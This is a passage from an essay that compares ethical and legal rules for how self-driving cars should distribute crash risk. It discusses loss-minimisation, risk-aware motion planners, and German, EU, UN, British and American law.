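Double effect, leximin and one reading of Foot give the same verdicts as the loss-minimising rule in all of these cases, so a person can reject consequentialism and still accept those verdicts. The serious disagreement is about the bystander in the pavement and crossing cases.

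The rules agree about the age case partly because of where the people happen to be standing, and none of them gives any weight to the child's youth. If the child and the two old people changed places, double effect, leximin and the driver version of Foot's ranking would send the car into the child, just as the loss-minimising rule would. The bystander rule would protect her, but only because of her position.

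### Can a programmed car let someone die?

Self-driving software sends commands to the steering and brakes many times a second, and holding the wheel straight is one of those commands. This weakens the case for treating the car as a passer-by, which is that the car is already moving when the danger appears and merely lets events continue by staying on course. That description might fit a human driver who freezes. On a bend, the car has to turn the wheel just to stay in its lane. If one person is in the lane and five are standing straight ahead on the outside of the bend, a car that followed a rule against turning the wheel would kill the five.

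The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't depend on whether the car turns, because a car that runs over three people kills them either way. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* points out that people treat a trolley as an extension of its driver's body, and that the driver of a private car usually counts as doing the harm that the car does. Nobody has a settled view of who, if anyone, counts as doing what a self-driving car does, but the article warns against concluding that constraints on doing harm don't apply to these cars. The company that writes the software and puts the car on the road seems to take the driver's place, so it can hardly claim that it merely failed to rescue the people its car ran over.

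The pavement case is a little less clear, because the company didn't put the obstacle there. But its car is carrying the five passengers towards the obstacle at speed, and if the car hits it, the company has at least helped to kill them. Foot's ranking therefore gives the bystander little protection even here.

The distinction between killing and letting die still matters when the threat comes from something other than the car. In Paulo and Kirchmair's case, the small car would let five pedestrians die if it drove on, and would kill its own passenger if it blocked the runaway car. This case, like that of the skidding motorcyclist, is a reason to limit the loss-minimising rule to crashes in which the car itself is the threat.

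Deciding in advance also makes the designer less like a passer-by. Nobody is in danger yet when she writes the program, so she can't say that she came across a threat and left it alone. A case Kamm invented in 1996 tests the further argument that she is free of constraints altogether, because she is only choosing a policy that improves everyone's chances. Nyholm (2023) recounts it in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Someone must program an ambulance either always to put getting dying patients to hospital quickly first, even if this means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. Suppose the first setting would save ten more patients a year and kill two pedestrians. Anyone equally likely to be any of the twelve would be safer with it. But most people would be horrified by an ambulance that ran people over to save time, so deciding in advance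 doesn't seem to make the killing acceptable.

Kamm thinks this case differs in important ways from real self-driving cars. According to Nyholm, she argues in a 2020 paper that the people in trolley cases are all equally innocent, whereas some of the people in a real crash may be more liable to harm because they caused it. She also argues that many of the car dilemmas people compare with the trolley problem don't raise its central question, which is why only certain people, using certain methods, may kill a few to save more. A drawing of a car that must hit one group or another usually doesn't raise that question. If Kamm is right, we can't simply program a car to follow our verdict about the switch or the footbridge.

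Nyholm reports that Keeling, who is less cautious, compares imaginary car dilemmas with the ideal gas law, which is useful in physics although no real gas obeys it exactly. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find out which considerations matter. It doesn't settle how much weight each should have in a real crash, which involves the fault and uncertainty that the imaginary cases leave out.

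Driving straight ahead therefore has no special moral status for a designer. If she wants the car to spare the bystander in the pavement case, her reason has to be about the bystander or the pavement, such as people's need for somewhere safe to walk. The code should then protect people on pavements whether the car would hit them by swerving or by going straight. This reason would give less protection to a motorist in the next lane, who is already among traffic. The designer also has to decide whether to override the protection to save fifty lives, and Foot's distinction doesn't set a threshold.

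### A car trained to be "Kantian"

Mbrice and colleagues trained one simulated driving policy to minimise casualties and another that they called Kantian. When braking could not prevent a collision, each policy had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics, compared pairs of simulated manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one. A second model learned to predict their choices. Its predictions had a weight of 0.7 in the policy's training reward, and fixed safety rules had a weight of 0.3.

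After two million training steps, the casualty-minimising policy chose the correct action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Without the human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, so that figure probably comes from a different measurement, such as an average during training.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the policy faithfully learned this preference. Their results only weakly support this. Swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the policy trained on feedback never swerved left. Hardly anyone would object morally to swerving left as such, so the failure looks more like a training fault than a learned preference for self-sacrifice. The researchers themselves say in a graph caption that the reward model overfitted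 to noise in the raters' preferences. Their labels also ignored passengers' deaths, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should often have scored as correct.

Two raters would be too few to prove much even if the training had gone well. If half of all students preferred self-sacrifice, two students picked at random would both prefer it one time in four. The researchers accept that their finding is about this pair, and that they can't separate individual quirks from what people generally think.

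The Kantian policy's task was much easier because the correct answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. A program could get a perfect score without using any information about them. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a check that their training system worked.

"Always stay on course" is a poor rendering of Kant. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. The rule requires a car to drive into three pedestrians even when the next lane is empty, which doesn't treat them as ends. Swerving doesn't usually treat anyone as a means, since a car that mounts the pavement to avoid an obstacle gains nothing from the bystander's being there. Kant also told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Someone who is sometimes a pedestrian could hardly will that every car should drive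 straight on, whoever is in the way. A Kantian may well object to killing the bystander, but would have to base the objection on what the car does to him.

The researchers' software included a better candidate for a non-consequentialist rule, a 100-point penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, but they left it off by default. The penalty would still let a car move into an empty lane, but it would weigh heavily against steering into a pedestrian.

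## From certain deaths to small risks

In the four test cases, the car knows exactly who will die on each path. Real cars may rarely be in that position. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth. He argues that a self-driving car should, in theory, never face an accident it can't prevent.

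This is too strong as a claim about all accidents. A cautious car can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, but someone may step out from behind a parked van five metres ahead. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 11 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. The software can also be wrong about what is in front of the car. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a machine on the road has no refresh button.

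Twohig is more convincing about dilemmas. A dilemma arises only when a crash is unavoidable and the car has a second path that endangers somebody else, with enough time and grip to take it. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the official American figure for 2024 as 39,254 road deaths, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles. Nobody knows how many of those deaths involved a choice between victims. If one in a thousand did, there were about 39 nationwide. San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*, reports that an American insurance institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes among Waymo's cars than among human drivers. If such cars did all the country's driving and cut deaths in the same proportion, the 39 would fall to about 13.

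### What the car can't detect

Even when a dilemma is real, the car might fail to detect it, since it may misjudge people's ages or miss someone standing behind another person.

The loss-minimising rule handles this uncertainty better than the life-year rule does, because expected deaths can be calculated without knowing people's ages or exactly how many people there are. Suppose the car clearly detects one pedestrian, and the software estimates a 40 per cent chance that a second is standing behind her. If anyone the car hits has a 50 per cent chance of dying, staying on course would cause 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.7 expected deaths.

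This method has the unwelcome side effect of making a person's weight depend on how well the car detects them. If the software is 90 per cent sure that an adult is a person and 60 per cent sure that a child is, the child counts two-thirds as much as the adult, though nobody wrote that into the formula. Hölzer traces such differences to the training data and testing as well as the sensors. Developers may have trained the software on too few images of some groups, and a team that checks only average performance may never notice. To correct this, engineers have to label their images by type of person, so a car that is supposed to ignore people's characteristics may need training data that records them.

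### The statistical trolley problem

The best reply to the rarity objection is that cars distribute risk all the time. Azim Shariff, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, grants in Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) that life-or-death choices will be uncommon. But he asks us to imagine a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If cars in this position always drive slightly closer to the bicycle lane, they will hit other vehicles a little less often and cyclists a little more often. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions or billions of trips the choice of position determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Shariff and his colleagues call this the "statistical trolley problem".

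Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet of cars passes between a truck and a cyclist a billion times a year. If the cars keep to the middle of the lane, the cyclist and the passenger each have a 1 in 100 million chance of dying on each pass, so ten cyclists and ten passengers die each year. Moving 20 centimetres towards the cyclist raises the cyclists' deaths to 15 and lowers the passengers' to seven. The loss-minimising rule keeps the cars in the middle, since 20 deaths are fewer than 22. If the same move lowered passengers' deaths to three, the rule would have every car move over, and each year five more cyclists and seven fewer passengers would die.

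*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* discusses a 2014 patent for a self-driving car that adjusts its position within the lane. Over millions of miles, this positioning would probably lead to slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers than for drivers of small cars. Because small cars are cheaper, this sensible-looking precaution could move risk towards people with less money.

Speed and following distance raise similar questions. Driving slowly past parked cars protects any pedestrian who might step out, but it delays the passengers. Following the vehicle in front closely saves road space but increases the danger to the people in that vehicle.

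Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a conflict of this everyday kind. A self-driving car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now. The experts consistently put safety first, but were more flexible about the traffic rule and gave some weight to efficiency, comfort and public acceptance.

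The loss-minimising rule gives no weight to the meeting. Taken literally, it requires the car to stay behind the cyclist for as long as overtaking would add any risk. It would even require the car to stay in the garage, since almost every journey puts somebody in slight danger. A rule based only on deaths can be used to choose between two ways of crashing, but in ordinary traffic it has to be one part of a larger formula.

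### Risk inside a motion planner

The motion planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, published in a journal in 2023, generates many possible paths for the next few moments, estimates the risk to every road user on each one, and takes the path with the lowest cost. It repeats this process a moment later.

Each road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. If severity means the chance of dying in the collision, these risks add up to *D*, so the loss-minimising rule applies to small risks without a new principle.

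Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. On the first path, the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, who would then have a 4 per cent chance of dying, so her risk of death is 4 in 100,000. The passenger is in no danger. The second path leaves the cyclist more room but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic, so the cyclist and the passenger each face a 2.5 in 100,000 risk of death.

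| Risk per 100,000 | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Difference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second path | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The loss-minimising rule favours the first path because its total risk is lower. A rule for equalising risk would favour the second, as would maximin, which minimises the risk to the person in most danger. In a million such encounters, 40 cyclists would die on the first path, and 25 cyclists and 25 passengers on the second. Choosing the second path would therefore result in 15 fewer cyclist deaths but 25 more passenger deaths.

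A planner has to estimate severity in a fraction of a second. Geisslinger and colleagues base their estimate mainly on how much the collision would change each party's speed, which depends on the other party's share of the combined mass. If a two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour runs into the back of a cyclist doing 10, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 19 miles per hour and the car's by about one. The planner converts each change into a harm score using American crash records of how often people are seriously injured. Its total is therefore closer to expected serious injuries than to expected deaths.

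The planner then sets each path's risk equal to the risk at its most dangerous moment. It does this because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent, so adding them would count the same danger many times. But under this rule, driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds can score the same as passing her in two.

### Mixing the principles

Geisslinger and colleagues don't think minimising total risk is enough. Their formula is a weighted sum of three main terms: the average risk, the average difference between people's risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. They call the last term maximin, but it differs from the maximin in the table because it ignores how likely the harm is. In the cyclist example, if the car would hit her at the same speed on either path, the worst harm is the same, so this term doesn't affect the choice between them.

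The first path then scores 2 for average risk and 4 for inequality, and the second scores 2.5 and 0. With equal weights, the totals are 6 and 2.5, so the planner takes the second path. It would take the first only if average risk had more than eight times the weight of inequality.

Equal weights can lead to a much worse choice. If a third path left the cyclist's risk at 4 and raised the passenger's to 4, it would score 4 for average risk and 0 for inequality. It would beat the first path, even though it helps nobody and endangers the passenger. Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid the problem by giving inequality less weight, or by considering it only when choosing between paths with similar totals.

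The term for the worst harm, by contrast, is far too large. A severity of 0.04 is about a thousand times the risks in the example, because each risk is a severity multiplied by a small probability. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the term by raising it to a power, but its influence then depends largely on the power they choose.

The team also includes a responsibility term, which gives less weight to anyone who helped create the danger. It works like the discount on jaywalkers' lives and has the same problems. The team left the size of the discount for later research. Motorists' weight is reduced slightly however well they drive, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road.

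Their way of keeping the car moving is more persuasive. The planner has a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path is below that limit, it balances risk against progress and comfort. If every path is above it, the planner chooses by risk alone. A society using this planner would have to decide how much danger it will accept in exchange for getting around, and the team doesn't suggest a figure.

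In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, they compared their mixed planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They concentrated on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. The mixed planner reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists well below the selfish planner's level, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the mixed and selfish planners. The team attributes this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

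The team left out the responsibility term because the other road users in these simulations didn't react to the car. The team also didn't compare its planner with one that minimised only total risk. The results are therefore evidence against selfish driving, but they don't show whether the equality and worst-harm terms improve on the loss-minimising rule.

### A car that learns to limit risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the same three terms to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The agent earned rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but had to keep its accumulated risk score below a limit. It trained on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and then drove in 75 new ones. The table gives the average risk (collision probability times harm) under the strictest limit,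 along with the results of a standard agent that had no risk score.

| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish: only the car's risk counts | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical: everyone's risk counts | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The biggest improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish agent exposed other people to only a quarter of the risk that the standard agent did, presumably because avoiding a collision to protect itself also protected whoever it would have hit. The further gain from counting everyone's risk was small compared with the variation between scenarios. Under the loosest limit, the selfish agent's car was slightly safer than the ethical agent's.

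In one test scenario, which resembles the cyclist example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to squeeze past, while the ethical agent kept its distance and didn't overtake.

Programming a goal doesn't guarantee that the car will learn it. A simpler version of the agent, with no memory of previous moments, put other people at more risk in its ethical mode (0.213) than in its selfish mode (0.158). Li and Okhrin also assumed that the car could perceive its surroundings reliably. To estimate the risk to cyclists and pedestrians during training, they used those people's actual later movements with random error added. A car on a real road couldn't know these movements in advance.

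### Sharing risk with other road users

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. A crash between a car and a truck, for example, is worse for the people in the car. A driver with a self-driving car in her blind spot is also much less able to predict its next move than the car is to predict hers.

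Their own planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of road users and has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk to the self-driving car, the altruistic setting minimises the risk to everyone else, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. The collective setting is in effect the loss-minimising rule, but it uses severity in place of death and adds a term for keeping to the planned route and speed. The important difference is that it gives each vehicle a single risk figure, however many people are inside.

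The team ran 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging lanes and on a highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. It delayed the car very little, which at the T-junctions covered about 1 per cent less distance than under the egoistic setting.

The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk, and other people were often not much safer than under the collective setting. This is a problem for the view that cars should consider only the people outside them. In an imaginary crash with two outcomes, the passenger's loss is always somebody else's gain, but in traffic a passenger can bear a large extra risk that makes other people hardly any safer.

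These simulations are also limited because the other vehicles never reacted to the car, and the team had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about it. The two studies' results also differ on whether protecting others puts passengers at greater risk, since Li and Okhrin found that the ethical agent's car was usually safer than the selfish agent's.

If the collective setting increases the risk to passengers, the increase is likely to be small. Suppose that self-driving cars had one serious crash every 100 million miles, that the collective setting added 8.7 per cent to that rate, and that all of the extra victims were passengers. Somebody who rode 10,000 miles a year would expect one additional serious crash in about 115,000 years.

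### Braking rather than swerving

Everyday planning does not settle what the car should do when a collision is seconds away. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, argues that the car should brake by default and not swerve.

His main reason is that nobody can predict well what a swerve will do. Other road users may react in unexpected ways, and the car may not have detected all of them. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit something. To justify a swerve, the software would have to estimate all this extra risk reliably, and Hölzer thinks that cars should brake until it can. (UN rules for some automated cars already set strict conditions for swerving.)

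Braking also does more good than the imaginary cases suggest. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. If the car brakes hard at once, it hits her at about 10 miles per hour, which she will very probably survive. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that is also steering sharply can't brake as hard and would hit anyone else at a higher speed.

A loss-minimiser can accept most of this. Suppose braking leaves the pedestrian with a 0.3 chance of dying, and the software can foresee only 0.05 expected deaths if the car swerves. If testing has shown that such swerves cause another 0.4 expected deaths that the software doesn't foresee, the total for swerving is 0.45, compared with 0.3 for braking, so the car should brake.

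A planner is prone to this kind of error because it compares many paths and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. A path is especially likely to come out lowest if the software has underestimated its danger. Someone who wants to minimise actual deaths should therefore distrust a manoeuvre whose estimate is very uncertain, even when the estimate is low.

The loss-minimiser and Hölzer disagree when the stakes are higher or the alternative is clearer. If five pedestrians each had a 0.3 chance of dying, braking would result in 1.5 expected deaths, and the loss-minimiser would have the car swerve despite the hidden danger. It would also have the car steer into the next lane if its sensors showed that the lane was empty for a long way in both directions. It would still have the car swerve in the barrier, pavement and crossing cases, where braking can't save anyone and every outcome is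 certain.

Hölzer also has reasons that don't depend on uncertainty. He thinks dilemmas will mostly result from somebody breaking the law, and he finds it questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. This reasoning supports braking in the crossing case but not in the barrier case, where the pedestrians in front of the car are crossing lawfully. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but it would weaken as sensors and predictions improved.

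### Which objections remain

Turning certain deaths into small risks weakens the objection that the rule violates people's rights. A bystander may well have a right not to have a car steered at him, but a cyclist can't have a right against every 1 in 100 million risk of death, because then nobody could drive. A non-consequentialist has to say how large a risk must be before imposing it wrongs someone. A natural way to build that threshold into a car's planner is to set a maximum acceptable risk for each person.

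This reply doesn't justify the verdict in the pavement case. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* points out that the official American figure of $9.4 million for preventing a death doesn't entitle anyone to pay that amount and kill a person. Officials use the figure to choose between safety improvements when they don't know whom these will save. Similarly, people can accept a lane position that will predictably lead to some deaths and still condemn a car that drives at a particular man on the pavement.

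The passenger's complaint about betrayal also weakens, because nobody in particular is sacrificed when the risk on every trip is slightly higher. The ex ante argument becomes more realistic because, over a lifetime of ordinary journeys, many people will be passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, and a low total risk will tend to benefit them in all three roles. Complaints about age mostly disappear, since a car usually has no data on anyone's age when it sets its lane position.

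People who never ride in cars can still object to software that reduces the total number of crashes. Hölzer warns that it may do so partly by moving danger from passengers to people outside the car. Suppose that human drivers in some city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians each year. One self-driving program would reduce occupant deaths to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 45, for a total of 65. Another would reduce occupant deaths to 30 and pedestrian deaths to 38, for a total of 68.

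The loss-minimising rule selects the first program, with 65 deaths rather than 68. Pedestrians can object that they are in more danger than before, for the sake of passengers who would have been much safer anyway. A regulator could require that self-driving cars leave no group of road users at greater risk than human drivers did, and minimise deaths within that limit. In this city, the requirement would lead to three more deaths a year. That is a serious loss, but it would fall on passengers whose risk had already halved.

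## What the law requires

According to Kirchmair, Germany was the first country to legislate comprehensively for self-driving cars. Its transport minister began by asking for ethical advice. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, philosophers, engineers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It proposed 20 rules, a few of which deal with unavoidable crashes.

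### The German Ethics Commission

Rule 7 ranks human life above property and animals, so a car must wreck a parked van or hit a dog if that prevents injury to a person. The loss-minimising rule gives the same result where lives are at stake. The commission admitted that its ranking could go wrong, because the damaged property might be an oil tanker or part of a city's power grid. It kept the ranking because engineers can program it and it should work in most cases.

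Rule 9 bears most directly on the choice between lives. It has four parts:

- A car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

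The ban on using personal features is consistent with a rule that counts everyone equally. But taken literally, the loss-minimising rule also requires a car to use someone's age to estimate whether they would survive, which the ban would presumably prevent.

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to contradict each other. The commission explains this with a version of the ex ante argument. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so minimising their number can be in everybody's interest, including that of the people who later die. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. However, it requires the program to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

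That condition is hard to meet. Suppose cars in the imaginary town, where half the people only walk and half only ride, switch from never swerving to minimising deaths. Yearly deaths per million fall from 3 to 1 for walkers and from 5 to 1 for riders, so both groups gain, but unequally. If there are instead ten pavement crashes for every barrier crash, the switch raises walkers' deaths from 3 to 10. A more lenient condition, that nobody's risk may rise, would permit the switch in the first case and forbid it in the second.

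The commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others would treat the victims as mere instruments. Yet the commission thought the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how to save as many as possible. Its members couldn't agree about this and recommended further study.

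In the pavement case, swerving would kill one person instead of five, but that person is a bystander who, unlike the passengers, isn't taking part in traffic. The commission says only that reducing injuries *may* be justifiable, but it flatly prohibits sacrificing uninvolved people, so the car should presumably stay on course. It should probably do the same in the crossing case, since the three adults helped to create the danger. In the age case, it has no reason to swerve, because the child's age can't count and swerving would kill more people.

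The barrier case is less clear. If the pedestrians count as uninvolved, the car can't sacrifice them for its passenger, so it should swerve. But the commission also holds that nobody may oblige a car's user to give up his life for others. In its example, children are playing on a hillside road and the car can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could choose to die, but the commission is troubled by a programmer making that choice for him. It doesn't decide what the car should do.

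### What Germany enacted

In 2021 the German parliament turned part of this advice into law. The main clauses are in section 1e of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's Road Traffic Act. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance, with human life ranking highest. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight the lives by personal characteristics.

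Kirchmair points out that parliament adopted neither the ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the greater number. A group's size isn't a personal characteristic, and a car that kills one person instead of three has reduced harm, so the wording of the act seems to permit the loss-minimising rule. But a German court would also have to consider the constitution, whose first article makes human dignity inviolable. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars take this to forbid offsetting lives.

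A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to von Hugo's remark about saving the one in the car. When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside, the rule forbids it to rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. This rules out every setting on the ethical knob that gives passengers more weight than other people. A car in the barrier case must not stay on course to favour its passenger.

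The decree's effect on the pavement case depends on what "subordinate" means. A car that swerves because five is more than one gives the bystander the same weight as each passenger. A critic can reply that the decree should prevent a car from driving at a man on the pavement to save the people inside it. Counting everyone equally seems to fit the wording better, since the car would also swerve to save five strangers in another vehicle.

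The act is stricter about instructions from humans. Each driverless car has a technical supervisor, a person who can instruct it to carry out a manoeuvre when it can't handle a situation alone. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the car must not carry it out and must stop in a safe place instead. This applies regardless of the number of people involved. The rule is reasonable when the car can stop, but it doesn't help when stopping is impossible.

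### The European Union

The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles dates from August 2022, and several of its clauses resemble the German ones. A car must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it must not weight people by personal characteristics, and it must not put protecting the people inside ahead of protecting those outside. It must also brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users.

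The duty to minimise risks is close to the loss-minimising rule, but the duty doesn't specify how to combine different people's risks. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, one path had the lower total risk and the other had the lower risk for whoever was in most danger, so a manufacturer could describe either path as minimising risks.

Under the regulation, a car's strategy should also take account of road users' vulnerability. The loss-minimising rule already does this to some extent, since a pedestrian is more likely to die in a collision than a belted passenger. If the clause means that pedestrians should be given extra weight, a car would sometimes have to protect them even when doing so increases the expected number of deaths.

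| Question | Loss-minimising rule | German commission | German law | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does human life come before property and animals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can personal features count? | Only in estimating survival | No | No | No |
| Can a car favour its passengers? | No | Not over uninvolved people | No | No |
| Should it save the greater number? | Yes | Perhaps | Not addressed | Not addressed |
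| Can it steer at an uninvolved person to save more people? | Yes | No | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Does it matter who created the danger? | No | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change these clauses. The amendment mainly concerns valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. Such a car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, since at these speeds the law can simply require it to stop in time.

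### UN, British and American rules

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. Its original version, in force from 2021, applied only to roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In an emergency, the car could brake as hard as necessary and could also steer around a hazard where appropriate, but it could not cross its lane marking. (Later amendments let cars change lanes and drive faster.)

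Although the regulation was not written with city pavements in mind, a car that kept to the same limit in a city would stay on course in all four test cases. Twelve people would die, compared with four under the loss-minimising rule. The limit resembles Hölzer's proposal that cars should brake by default, and it is easy to program because the car only has to locate the line.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Act has no clause on choosing between lives. The comparison with a careful and competent driver is little help in the pavement case, because careful and competent people disagree about what to do. The standard also doesn't specify how risk should be shared, since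 a fleet could be much safer than human drivers in total while putting pedestrians at slightly greater risk.

In its 2016 guidance, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked manufacturers to address ethical considerations, including situations in which a car can protect one person only by endangering another. The agency dropped the topic from its 2017 guidance. There seems to be no federal or state rule about whose life a car should save.

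That leaves ordinary traffic law and the duty to take reasonable care. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives the example of a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist when nothing is coming the other way. On this view, the car acted lawfully even if it violated the traffic code, because it had to cross the line to prevent a crash and still took due care towards everyone else on the road. This defence would be much harder to use for a swerve into a bystander, to whom the company also owes a duty of care.

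### The defence of necessity

A driver who kills one person to save several might plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent something worse. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) asks whether the defence could also protect someone who programs a car to do the same. The answer depends on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. A justified act, such as killing in legitimate self-defence, isn't wrong in the circumstances. An excused act is wrong, but the person isn't to blame for it, as when a bank clerk hands over money at gunpoint.

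Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, on the grounds that extreme pressure overwhelms a person's will. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, passengers forced a man off a rope ladder and into the sea because he was blocking their escape. A driver with a second to react is under similar pressure, but a programmer works at a desk and has months to change her mind. If the swerve is wrong, a court could therefore excuse the driver but not the programmer.

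The Ethics Commission similarly holds that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards by looking at one driver's circumstances, and the commission doesn't think engineers can turn that judgement into a general instruction. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a crowded passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable but, as Kirchmair points out, this doesn't mean the railway should install equipment to do the same thing automatically.

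The programmer therefore needs a justification, and English courts have rarely accepted one for killing an innocent person. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a companion who was probably dying. The queen then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

In 2000, however, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Doctors expected both to die within six months if they were not separated. Santoni de Sio identifies three special features of the case. The weaker twin was preventing the other's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and judges approved the operation in advance after hearing from experts.

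A legislature could officially approve the loss-minimising rule by enacting it. But every swerve in the four test cases kills somebody who would have lived if the car had stayed on course, so none of these swerves closely resembles the operation.

Santoni de Sio invents a case that does. Six vehicles are about to fall from a high bridge, which would kill everyone in them. A programmer called Aisha has designed her car to push off the vehicle that would otherwise take the rest with it. Its only occupant is a toddler, who will die whatever happens. Aisha's position seems similar to the surgeons'. The loss-minimising rule also favours the push, but so would many of its critics, since the toddler loses almost nothing by it. Santoni de Sio accepts that the case is far-fetched and that cars can't detect all of this. Aisha might add that she didn't aim at any specific person, because she didn't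 know who would be on the bridge. He thinks this could defeat a charge of intentional murder, but not one of manslaughter.

A defender of the loss-minimising rule can answer that careful thought should count in the rule's favour. If swerving is right, the programmer doesn't need an excuse for having planned it. This is a good reply, and it shows that the law of excuses doesn't determine whether the rule is right. But the defender still has to show that swerving is right, and can't do so by appealing to our sympathy for frightened drivers.

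Kirchmair looks for a justification in the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. He argues that crash software differs from an order to shoot down a plane because it mostly involves probabilities rather than targeted killing. His argument is persuasive for small risks, but it doesn't cover the pavement case, where the bystander is certain to die.

Manufacturers face a similar difficulty. The Ethics Commission compares crash software to an airbag. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the maker isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. The comparison works well for a car that misjudges a swerve, but less well for one that hits a bystander because its makers programmed it to, since that car hasn't malfunctioned.

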